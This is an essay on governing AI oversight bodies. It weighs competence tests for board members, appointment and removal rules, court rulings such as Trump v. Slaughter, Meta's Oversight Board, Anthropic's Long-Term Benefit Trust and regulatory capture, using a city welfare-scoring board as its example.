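The philosopher Jason Brennan begins his defence of tests with juries. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, one that convicts because of a conspiracy theory and one that convicts a man for being Muslim. He argues that the defendant would have no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even a correct one. Under the "competence principle" he derives from these cases, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, if those who decide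 are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decide incompetently or unreasonably.

Few people would object to applying this to judges or police officers. Brennan, controversially, also applies it to voters, because they too hold power over others. He suggests allowing only people who pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates to vote. Philosophers call a system an epistocracy if its laws make knowledge a condition of political power.

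A voter test is easy to confuse with a candidate test, which lets everyone vote but limits whom they can choose. A test after selection is milder than either, because anyone can be elected or drawn by lot, but new members must reach a standard before they vote on the board's business. Suppose a welfare applicant with little schooling wants to serve on the city's board. A voter test could stop her from choosing its members, a candidate test could keep her off the ballot, and a test after selection could require her to take a course before she votes as a member.

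The competence principle gives a stronger reason to test board members than to test voters. One voter in a large city almost never changes a result. On a board of nine whose members are each right 60 per cent of the time, a member casts the deciding vote whenever the other eight split evenly, which happens in about 23 per cent of votes. But the principle concerns decisions that people cannot refuse, so it gives little reason to test the members of a board that only advises.

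The principle also applies to each decision separately. As Brennan argues, a jury that decides most cases well still wrongs a defendant whose case it decides carelessly. A board member who passed an exam could still vote without reading the file, so the principle also calls for written reasons and a way to challenge them.

### Estlund's two objections

David Estlund, another philosopher, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them. But he thinks it is a mistake, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy", to conclude that these people may rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argues that even if Catholics were right about what the laws should be, they would not be everyone else's legitimate bosses, and neither would economists. For Estlund, political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points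 of view, including some mistaken ones, and reasonable people who agree that competence matters can still disagree about who has it.

Brennan replies that he only wants to keep incompetent people from holding power, not to put experts in charge. This reply is convincing for an easy test that screens out gross ignorance, but less so for a hard one, because a test that only a tenth of the city can pass puts that tenth in charge.

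Estlund raises his other objection in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), which examines John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund grants that education improves judgement, other things being equal. But educated people may also be disproportionately white, rich or male, and the biases that come with this could outweigh what they have learned. Philosophers call this the demographic objection.

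One possible remedy is to choose a group of educated people with the same mix of race, class and sex as the population. Estlund answers that a doubter could still suspect that the group contains too many racists, which would be hard to measure, or has some harmful trait that nobody has thought of. If the suspicion is reasonable, even if unproven, the group's extra power lacks a justification that every reasonable person could accept.

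Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, turn this suspicion into a statistical argument. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because they were more at risk to begin with. Knowledge could work the same way. Suppose a candidate for the city's board with neither statistical training nor a career with AI vendors has a 60 per cent chance of spotting a fault in the scoring system. The training adds 10 percentage points, and the career subtracts 20. Everyone who passes the test has the training and 80 per cent of them have had the career, while nobody who fails has the training and 10 per cent have had the career. On average, those who pass then have a 54 per cent chance of spotting the fault, and those who fail have a 58 per cent chance. The test would select the worse group even though the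 training helps everyone who has it.

In 2011 Brennan accepted for the sake of argument that a voter exam would be unjust for Estlund's reasons, but argued that rule by incompetent voters is worse. Reasonable people can also dispute a minimum voting age, and he does not consider that a terrible injustice. People who fail an exam can study and try again. If members of an oppressed group fail more often, Brennan thinks the injustice lies in their upbringing. He likewise considers it fair to require surgeons to have a medical degree, even if past oppression kept some people out of medical school.

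Brennan later argued that democracies have the same problem, because advantaged people are more likely to vote. *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) ranks eight systems by how much extra influence they give the advantaged. A lottery that trains the people it selects comes second best, ahead of universal suffrage. Restricted suffrage, which he had defended in 2011, comes last.

### From an electorate to a board of nine

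Estlund's argument about experts and bosses is weaker against a board. A resident who cannot join it keeps her vote in every other election, and cities already require qualifications for many posts. Estlund is not sure he would reject the extra power of judges and appointed officials. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy can produce rule by more competent people in ways that avoid both his objections. If an elected council sets up the board and can change the test, the specialists' authority comes from voters as well as from their exam results.

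But the argument still applies when the board decides a question of values, such as whether catching 50 more frauds justifies investigating another 950 honest people.

The demographic objection is at least as strong against a board. Nine people cannot reflect a whole city, and a test that rewards schooling would probably exclude many of the people the system scores. Brennan's comparison with surgeons fits poorly here, because patients mostly want the same thing from an operation, while a board has to weigh one group's losses against another's gains. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, also objects that Brennan confuses competence with trustworthiness, which an exam does not measure.

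The city could check part of Estlund's suspicion. Ingham and Wiens point out that reasonable people disagree about which option is best in most political decisions, so it is hard to show that knowledgeable voters choose better. But there is a correct answer to whether a system flags honest women more often than honest men, so the city could give old audit files with known faults to people who had passed the test and people who had failed it. If those who passed found no more faults, the city should drop the test. This comparison would not reveal a hidden prejudice against welfare recipients.

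### How registrars used literacy tests

Officials can use a test to exclude particular people, as American voter literacy tests show. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to be able to read a section of it, or to understand or interpret a section read to them. Other Southern states had similar rules. The local registrar usually chose the passage and judged the answer, so he could give an easy question to a white applicant and a hard one to a Black applicant.

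In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the US Supreme Court described how registrars applied voter literacy tests. A registrar in Panola County, Mississippi, asked Black applicants to interpret a provision on the interest rate of the Chickasaw School Fund. In Forrest County, the registrar rejected six Black college graduates, three with master's degrees. A white applicant in Louisiana passed by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH".

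The federal government sued individual registrars, but the cases were slow, and a state that lost could switch to another method of exclusion. Congress therefore stopped trying to make the tests fair. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended them in any state or county that had used one in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted in that year's presidential election. The Act also let the federal government send examiners to register voters. Congress extended the suspension to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent before the Act to about 60 per cent in 1967, although federal examiners and registration drives also contributed.

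In 1969 the Supreme Court refused to let Gaston County, North Carolina, bring back its test. The county had given Black children inferior, segregated schools, so even an impartial test would have continued the harm. This reasoning is a good answer to Brennan's argument about surgeons, at least when the authority that sets the test also caused the difference in schooling. Estlund considers the demographic objection one of the best reasons for rejecting such tests.

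A modern exam with fixed questions and anonymous marking would remove most of the registrars' discretion. The city would need equally strict rules for exemptions and interviews, where officials could again treat similar candidates differently.

### The Rajbala judgment

In 2015 the Indian state of Haryana required candidates for village, block and district councils to have a minimum level of schooling. Most men had to have passed class 10. Women needed class 8, as did men from the Scheduled Castes, the official term for Dalits. A Dalit woman needed only class 5 to run for an ordinary seat on a village council. Candidates also needed a working toilet at home and could not have unpaid electricity bills.

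The state had some reason for concern. About 30 per cent of the council members elected in 2010 were illiterate, according to *From Margins to Mainstream* (Mangat, Ahmed and Gill, 2025). *Educational Qualifications of Village Leaders in North India* (McManus, 2014) reports that 45 per cent of village heads in three districts of neighbouring Rajasthan could not read a simple paragraph, and that villages with uneducated heads received fewer benefits from large development programmes. This doesn't prove that schooling made the difference, because poor villages may have both less educated leaders and worse services.

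Three would-be candidates without the necessary schooling challenged Haryana's law. The table uses data on rural residents over 20 from the Supreme Court of India's *Rajbala & Others Versus State of Haryana & Others* (2015).

| Group | Share who had not completed primary school |
|---|---|
| All men | 30% |
| All women | 57% |
| Dalit men | 41% |
| Dalit women | 68% |

These figures are minimums for most posts, because candidates needed class 8 or class 10 and the data grouped people who had reached those levels with people who had stopped after primary school. The petitioners estimated that the law disqualified about 57 per cent of the people subject to the class 10 requirement and 80 per cent of those subject to the class 8 requirement.

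The court upheld the law, holding that judges could not strike down a statute merely for being arbitrary and that schooling was relevant to running a council. A summary by the law reporter AIR Online describes the number of people affected as "immaterial". A city designing an oversight board should care a great deal about how many people its test excludes, even if the court's reading of India's constitution is defensible.

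The rule also excluded people who had already shown they could do the job. BOOM's *Why Ashubi Khan's Pioneering Run Ends Today* describes a village head who led Haryana's first all-women council in 2005 and worked with mostly illiterate colleagues for a decade. The judgment ended her time in office.

Mangat and colleagues found that Dalit women's share of council seats rose from 11.3 per cent in 2010 to 13.4 per cent in 2016, and that they also won more seats beyond those reserved for them. But because some seats were reserved for them, many Dalit women could lose the right to stand without the group losing those seats. Comparing two elections also cannot show what the schooling rule caused, or whether better-off Dalit women replaced poorer ones. Similarly, if the city reserved two seats for welfare applicants but kept a hard test, both could go to graduates who had claimed benefits for a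 few months.

Rajasthan had introduced its own rule a few months before Haryana. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), candidates for village head generally needed a class 8 education, and candidates for the higher councils needed class 10. Such a rule does not ensure that the qualified person makes the decisions. In The Caravan's *What the Ground Reality of the Panchayati Raj Act in Rajasthan*, villagers named Vedpal Tholia as their village head, although the post belonged to his daughter-in-law Suman, a graduate.

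Rajasthan's legislature repealed its education requirement for village council candidates in February 2019. Firstpost's *Rajasthan's brief experiment with education criteria at panchayats* reports that villagers thought educated council heads had performed well, while activists objected that state and national legislators faced no such requirement.

### Who writes the syllabus

A test can favour one group through its mix of questions, even if every question is correct and every marker is honest. Suppose the city's exam has 15 questions on how AI models work and five on welfare law and appeals, with a pass mark of 14. An engineer who gets 80 per cent of the technical questions and 40 per cent of the legal ones right scores 14 on average. A welfare adviser who gets half of the technical questions and 90 per cent of the legal ones right scores 12. If the exam instead had ten questions of each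 type, the engineer would score 12 and the adviser 14.

Whoever writes the syllabus therefore decides which risks candidates must learn about. AI companies would be well placed to influence it, because they employ many of the people who understand the newest systems and could afford to offer free courses. Examiners from these companies might ask a lot about accuracy and security but little about how a false accusation affects a family, or when a department should not score people at all. This could happen unintentionally, since people tend to set questions on what they know. Candidates would learn the companies' priorities along with the statistics, so the vendor could influence new members before they reviewed any files.

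Other groups could do the same. An academic department might overvalue its own methods, and a campaign group worried about AI catastrophes might leave little room for welfare errors.

Brennan acknowledges this danger with voter exams, which he says invite "abuse and institutional capture". Interest groups might fight for control of the agency that runs them, and the party in power might use them to exclude its opponents. He hopes citizens would watch closely, because they get angry when someone tries to take away their votes, but far fewer people would notice a change to the exam syllabus for an AI board. His suggestion to start with a small trial is more useful here, because a city could test an exam on volunteers before using it to exclude anyone.

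The city could also limit the share of examiners with ties to the industry, and have welfare lawyers and former applicants write some of the questions. It should publish the syllabus, past papers, and pass rates by sex, income and previous employer. The public could then see whether most successful candidates had worked for AI vendors. These precautions would take money and time, and the examiners would probably argue about what to include in the test.

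### Less exclusive ways to get competence

The city could choose members first and train them afterwards. Paying nine members $200 a day each for ten days of training would cost $18,000, plus the teachers' fees, every time the whole board changed. The training would also delay the board's work, and people with jobs or small children might find ten days hard to spare. Some members might still not understand error rates, and the city would then have to let them vote or remove people whom the voters had chosen. A company that supplied the teachers could influence members, as it could through an exam or the briefing of a citizens' panel.

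Reserved seats for specialists would leave the other seats open to anyone. If two specialists are each right 90 per cent of the time and seven other members 60 per cent of the time, and all vote independently, the majority is right about 86 per cent of the time, up from 73 per cent if ordinary members held all nine seats. The city might have to pay the specialists more than the other members, because they could earn more elsewhere, and there would be two fewer seats for everyone else. A more serious problem is that the board could come to depend on the specialists. If the two always agreed and the other seven followed them, the board would be right 90 per cent of the time, but a vendor would have to win over only two people.

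Independent technical staff could do the calculations without a vote. Suppose the city hires two analysts for the board at a total cost of $250,000 a year. That is $25 for each of its 10,000 welfare applications, which probably makes this the most expensive of these options. The analysts would have time to work through logs that part-time members could not read. But members who cannot check the analysts' work must trust them to choose which figures to show. At further expense, an outside team could repeat a sample of the calculations, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

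A cheaper option is a test with no pass mark. Every candidate would take the same exam, and the city would publish the scores before the election or appointment. Voters could still choose a welfare applicant with a low score because she knew what an investigation was like, and the board could use her answers to decide what training she needed. This largely avoids Estlund's objection, because no examiner decides who may hold power. But voters might ignore the scores, or newspapers might treat 14 out of 20 as an unofficial pass mark. People who left school early might also not stand if their neighbours would see a poor result. The city could reduce this risk by publishing scores by subject, so voters could see that a candidate with 11 out of 20 had answered every question about appeals correctly.

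## Appointment, funding and removal of members

Any power that lets the public punish a bad overseer also lets a government or company punish a good one, whether members come from a scientific panel, an election or an exam. Suppose a mayor buys a scoring system, and a member of the city's oversight board publishes the finding that honest women face twice the risk of investigation that honest men do. The mayor dismisses her. The mayor also dismisses a member who has missed eight meetings in a row and signs whatever the vendor sends him. Taking away the mayor's power to dismiss members would have prevented both dismissals.

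No rule removes this conflict. At most, a city can divide the powers to appoint, pay and dismiss members, so that the people with the strongest motive to punish a member cannot do it alone.

### Who appoints, and for how long

A mayor who appoints all nine members can pick people who already like her AI system. If the mayor, the council and a judge each choose three, no single official can fill the board, but each may still choose loyalists, and voters will not know whom to blame if the board is poor. If members choose their own successors, politicians have no say, but the members may appoint people who think as they do.

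Google's first ethics council failed at the appointment stage. On 26 March 2019 the company announced that it had chosen eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. They included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

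Google's advisory council could reasonably include a conservative, since people of all political views use the company's products. But Google had not asked anyone outside the company to comment on the candidates, so the argument about whom the council should represent began only after the appointments. A public shortlist would have brought out the objections earlier, though it might not have settled them. The members also had no protected term, and Google could quickly abolish the council whenever it chose.

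Long terms let members outlast an official who dislikes their decisions, and staggered terms stop one official from replacing everyone at once. If a mayor appoints nine members to six-year terms, with three seats falling vacant every two years, she fills six seats in a single four-year term. With nine-year terms and one vacancy each year, she fills only four, and needs a second term or an early resignation to get a majority. The same delay applies when voters elect a new mayor because they dislike the board.

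A member who wants another term also has to please whoever grants it. James Madison relied on this in 1789, when he proposed a limited term for the official who would check the US Treasury's accounts. According to a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he expected the official to depend on the Senate because it would have to consent to each reappointment. A non-renewable term ends this dependence, but it forces out experienced members and takes away a reward for good work.

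Removal only for cause means a member keeps her seat unless she commits a listed offense, such as neglecting her duties or taking a bribe. This prevents dismissal for an unwelcome finding, but it also protects members who are merely slow or often wrong. The rule is weak if a mayor who wants to remove her can decide what counts as neglect. A member needs to know the charge, be able to answer it, and be able to take the dispute to someone other than her accuser.

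### Money, later jobs and declarations

A council that cannot dismiss the members can still cut the board's budget. If it votes on the budget every year, it could cut the $250,000 for the board's two analysts a month after a critical report. A budget fixed for several years prevents this, although the council then cannot quickly stop the board from wasting money. The city could also fund the board with a charge on each AI contract it signs, but the board would then lose income whenever it vetoed a system.

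Research on officials' later employment gives conflicting results. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who later joined law firms that defended companies against it had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show future employers how good they were. The results looked less reassuring for lawyers in the Washington office.

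A statistician on the city's board could impress a vendor either by being lenient or by finding faults that the vendor's own staff had missed. A two-year ban on working for any company the board has examined would make it harder to trade leniency directly for a job. It would also discourage the people with the most useful skills from serving, unless the city paid them enough to make up for the lost opportunities.

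Public declarations of interest let outsiders look for ties that colleagues overlook, and critics have faulted the UN's AI panel for keeping its members' declarations private. But public declarations intrude on members' privacy and can backfire. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they could keep it secret, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A board therefore also needs a rule on when a member with a conflict must leave the room.

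### Written reasons and court review

Written reasons make it harder for members to decide on grounds they would be embarrassed to admit. If the board approves the scoring system, it should state the error rates it relied on and why it considered them acceptable. Writing these reasons takes time, and members may fall back on stock phrases that would fit any decision.

Reasons also let a court check whether the board followed its procedure, stayed within its powers and had evidence for its conclusion, without redoing the statistics. Such review protects the city from a reckless board, but a vendor with good lawyers could use repeated appeals to delay a suspension for years. If the vendor can challenge a suspension but applicants cannot challenge an approval, the board has a reason to approve doubtful systems, because only its suspensions can end up in court.

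### The end of Humphrey's Executor

Removal for cause has a long history in American law. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, over policy disagreements. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

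The Supreme Court ruled for the executor in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It reasoned that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so the commissioners did not exercise the president's executive power. Congress later created many other agencies whose members the president could not freely dismiss. The FTC had several of the protections described above. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), its five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, with a limit on how many could belong to one party.

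In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts based the decision on what the FTC does. It writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against businesses in its own proceedings and sues companies in federal court. The majority considers all three executive powers, so the people who use them must answer to the president. Slaughter argued that Congress could protect some officials from removal if it did so reasonably. Roberts replied that on this view Congress could take control of whole departments, including Commerce and Education.

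He also argued that when the president controls an agency, voters know whom to blame for its failures and can vote him out. Officials insulated from the president, he added, often end up more dependent on Congress. This democratic argument is a serious objection to independent agencies, and it resembles Bovens's demand that every official answer to someone who can impose consequences.

But a president could appoint regulators who suit an industry and lose hardly any votes over it, as Besley and Coate argued about governors. Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026), accused the majority of giving the president a power "unknown even to the English Crown". The ruling reaches well beyond the FTC. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)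 reports that Trump has also dismissed Democratic members of other agencies, whose work includes protecting people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

On the same day, the court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, claiming he had cause. The court voted five to four to leave in place an order keeping her in office while the case continues. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the majority objected that the administration had not let her argue her case. Ballotpedia quotes Roberts as writing that lifting the order would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment". Her case shows how much a for-cause rule depends on a hearing, though she could still lose, depending on the facts.

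### What Congress could still create

Suppose Congress set up a five-member AI commission that licensed advanced models, wrote safety rules and fined companies. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could dismiss a commissioner for refusing a licence to a company the president favoured. Congress could still require Senate approval for a replacement, but this would give limited protection because the president could leave the seat empty. Dismissals in 2025 left the FTC with two members, both Republicans, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

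A commission that only investigated and reported would have a better chance of keeping its members' protection from removal. The Supreme Court distinguished the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress. It also said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. Such a commission might inspect AI models, examine incidents like the breach of Hugging Face and publish its findings. But it would have to leave enforcement to an agency the president controls, and the court did not say how far the commission could force companies to hand over documents.

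The Federal Reserve is a poor precedent for stronger protection from removal because no AI regulator has a comparable history. The court connected the Fed's possible exemption from presidential removal power to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which operated in the early republic outside full presidential control.

Congress also has to consider what would happen if a court later struck down the commissioners' protection from removal. In earlier cases the Supreme Court struck down only that protection and left the rest of the agency intact. Legislators who gave an AI commission great power because they expected it to be independent could therefore end up giving that power to the president. They could write into the law that the commission's power to license and fine would lapse if the protection fell, but then an AI company that disliked the commission would have a strong reason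 to sue. Legislators would have to decide whether a politically controlled regulator would be worse than a weak one.

The ruling concerns the president's powers under the federal constitution. Whether a mayor can dismiss members of a city's AI board depends on state and local law.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A company that creates its own oversight body can choose what protections the members get. Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company accepted that executives should not decide alone which posts stay on its platforms.

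Facebook chose the Oversight Board's four co-chairs, who then helped it select the other early members. The board's own members now lead the search for new ones. Each member may serve up to three terms of three years. A trust pays the members, and its trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decided a case. Facebook put $130 million into the trust in 2019, and Meta added $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back, but the money will run out, and members who expect to need more have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

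Meta must follow the board's decisions on whether a particular post stays up. It must respond publicly to the board's recommendations and policy advisory opinions, which concern its general rules, but it need not follow them. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is a respectable record for advice, but a clearer error message counts the same as a change that costs the company money, so Meta could reach 75 per cent while rejecting the most important recommendation.

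In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using fact-checkers in the United States and relax its rules on what users may post. In April its oversight board criticised the changes as hasty (Milmo, 2025, *Meta's moderation changes were too hasty, oversight board says*). It also faulted the company for leaving up three posts from the previous summer's riots in Britain. The board could decide what happened to those posts, but not whether Meta changed the rules for everyone. A welfare board with the same powers could not raise the threshold that had flagged the other 799 honest applicants, though it could make the city reopen one applicant's case.

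Yoshino and Lemos, who both sit on the board, want AI companies to set up similar bodies. They ask for irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, members from around the world and published reasons. They also want binding decisions clearly separated from advice, and they want the company to respond publicly to both. Their experience makes the list worth taking seriously, but they also have a stake in the proposal. In *What We're Working on Next*, their co-chair Carozza (2026) announced that the board would expand its work for Meta "and the wider tech industry", with a focus on AI and young people.

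Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, questions whether Meta's Oversight Board has the capacity and regional reach to identify systemic harms and change product decisions (Bhattacharya, in *Meta’s Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge*). Overseers who mostly hear appeals would act too late when an AI company releases a model for anyone to download, because the company cannot recall the copies, whereas Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed.

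### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees the company by choosing its directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power from a special class of shares. In 2023 these shares entitled it to elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before the company's public offering, provides for the trust to elect and remove a majority of the board.

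The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To block a model they thought too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. The power to replace directors is a serious threat in a long dispute, but a weak one if the company plans to release the model next week.

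People other than the trustees can change or override the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the arrangement. The October filing gives the seven founders a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders include the chief executive and the president, so the managers whom the trust's directors supervise would have a large say in whether to override it.

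An override may be justified because the trustees choose their own successors, and without one nobody could act if they became careless or captured. But it would be safer to give this power to someone the trust does not indirectly supervise, such as a court that could replace trustees who had breached their duties. Yoshino and Lemos also object to the trust's secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, and trustees serve one-year terms. If a trustee leaves at the end of a term, outsiders have no good way to tell whether she left by choice or because she lost an argument.

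Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the company is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder to replace the board quickly.

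### How AI companies influence policy

Rules on appointment and pay assume that companies try to influence their overseers. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies do this. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten described influence over academic research, and nine described control of information that policymakers need. Seven mentioned the companies' prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

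In the 17 interviews, the experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Their answers are useful for deciding where to look for company influence, but they are informed opinions and don't show how often companies succeed in shaping regulation.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the committee drafting technical standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies. Writing such standards requires engineers, many of whom work for companies. Their seats gave these members an opportunity to shape the rules, but finding out whether and how they used it would require comparing successive drafts.

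A federal AI bill drafted by Anthropic, which leaked in autumn 2026, shows agenda-setting more directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered the draft stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company that writes the first draft can influence which options legislators debate, even if they later reject many of its clauses.

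### When influence amounts to capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars and journalists assert capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They define it as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore do three things:

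- State what the public interest requires, clearly enough for others to dispute it.
- Show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A decision that benefits industry is not enough to show that industry has captured the regulator. Carpenter showed in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that large, established drug companies could get faster approvals because the regulator knew them better. Similarly, if the city's board let the welfare department investigate another 950 honest people, the decision might please the vendor, but the members might have made it only because they were afraid of looking soft on fraud.

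Some accusations against Anthropic fall well short of this standard. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR, which evaluates Anthropic, was compromised because foundations linked to an Anthropic investor, Dustin Moskovitz, supported it. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Even if Bass traced the money correctly, he would have to show that it changed METR's findings. METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds, which is evidence against his claim, though one unwelcome finding cannot rule out influence elsewhere.

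In the opinion column *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, published a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, Wilcox (2026) accuses the company of stirring up fear to obtain rules that hurt its competitors. He cites its lobbying for limits on chip exports and its hiring of former officials, which are evidence of action by the company. But Wilcox thinks capture would produce too much regulation, while the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared too little. To settle this disagreement, both sides first have to say which rules would serve the public, as Carpenter and Moss require, because more evidence of lobbying would not be enough.

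The standard is demanding and may miss real cases. Companies rarely write down an intention to capture anyone, and they hold much of the evidence. Experts who slowly come to share the industry's outlook may also serve its interests without anyone having planned it. The standard is sensible for accusing a particular body, but a city does not have to meet it before adopting precautions. For example, a city can ban gifts from vendors without proving that a gift has ever changed a vote.

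### Three sets of rules for the welfare board

The table shows three ways the city could apply these rules. The "sealed" board has the strongest protection from outside pressure.

| Rule | Mayor's board | Sealed board | Divided board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Mayor chooses | Members choose their successors | Council chooses after a public hearing |
| Term | One year, renewable | Ten years, renewable by the other members | Six years, staggered, not renewable |
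| Removal | Mayor, for any reason | Other members only | Two-thirds of the council, for listed causes, after a hearing |
| Money | Mayor decides each year | Permanent endowment | Council fixes it for four years |
| Later jobs with vendors | Allowed | Allowed | Banned for two years |
| Declarations of interest | To the mayor | To the other members | Public |
| Written reasons | Not required | Not required | Published |
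| Court review | None | None | Applicants, the department and vendors can appeal |

On the mayor's board, the member who reported the higher risk to honest women would lose her seat within a year. The member who missed eight meetings would also be removed in that time, but only if the mayor objected to the absences, and the mayor might prefer a member who never reads the files.

The sealed board would protect the first member from the mayor, so an advocate of independence might choose it. But suppose that over several years its members grow friendly with the vendor's staff, choose successors who think as they do and approve the plan to investigate another 950 honest people. The council cannot replace them or cut their budget. The board gives applicants no reasons they could dispute, no court will hear them, and newspapers cannot find out who used to work for the vendor. Nobody has paid a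 bribe, and one could defend most of these rules individually as safeguards, but together they leave the board answerable to no one.

Under the divided rules, the council would need two-thirds of its votes to dismiss the member who published the finding. It would also have to name a permitted cause, hear her reply and defend the dismissal before a judge if she appealed. Dismissing the absent member would take some months, but his attendance record would make the case easy to prove. The rules would protect her less well if the mayor's party held two-thirds of the council and the local judges were reluctant to oppose it.

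If the city insisted on the sealed board, it should at least require the board to publish its reasons and let courts review its decisions. A judge who found that the board had ignored the error rates could cancel its approval of the 950 extra investigations. The members would then have to decide again and explain their decision properly, but none would lose a seat for reaching an unpopular conclusion, and the board would keep its budget.

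## Combining experts and citizens in one structure

Rules on appointment and removal can protect an honest overseer, but they don't make experts representative of the public or give citizens the skills to audit a model. Many proposals therefore give the two groups different jobs in one structure. Experts establish what the AI system does, and citizens decide which of its errors are acceptable.

In the city that scores welfare applications, the experts could start with the threshold for investigation. Moving it changes how many frauds the system catches and how many honest people it sends to investigators. The experts might offer the citizens three options.

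| Applications flagged | Frauds caught, of 300 | Honest people investigated | Extra honest people investigated per extra fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 130 | 370 | about 3 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | about 6 |
| 2,000 | 250 | 1,750 | 19 |

No statistical method can determine which row the city should choose. Someone who considers an investigation a minor nuisance may accept the last row, while someone who has had an investigator in her home may find even the first too harsh. This arrangement prevents experts from presenting their own preference as a finding and citizens from overriding an inconvenient error rate by vote. But it depends on experts being able to describe the system without making value judgements of their own.

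### Choosing what to measure

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, disputed this assumption in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of scientists who advise American regulators. She argued that advisers negotiate the boundary between science and policy rather than finding it ready-made. The table above, for example, counts investigations but not the people who never apply because they fear being investigated, so citizens who rely on it will not weigh that harm.

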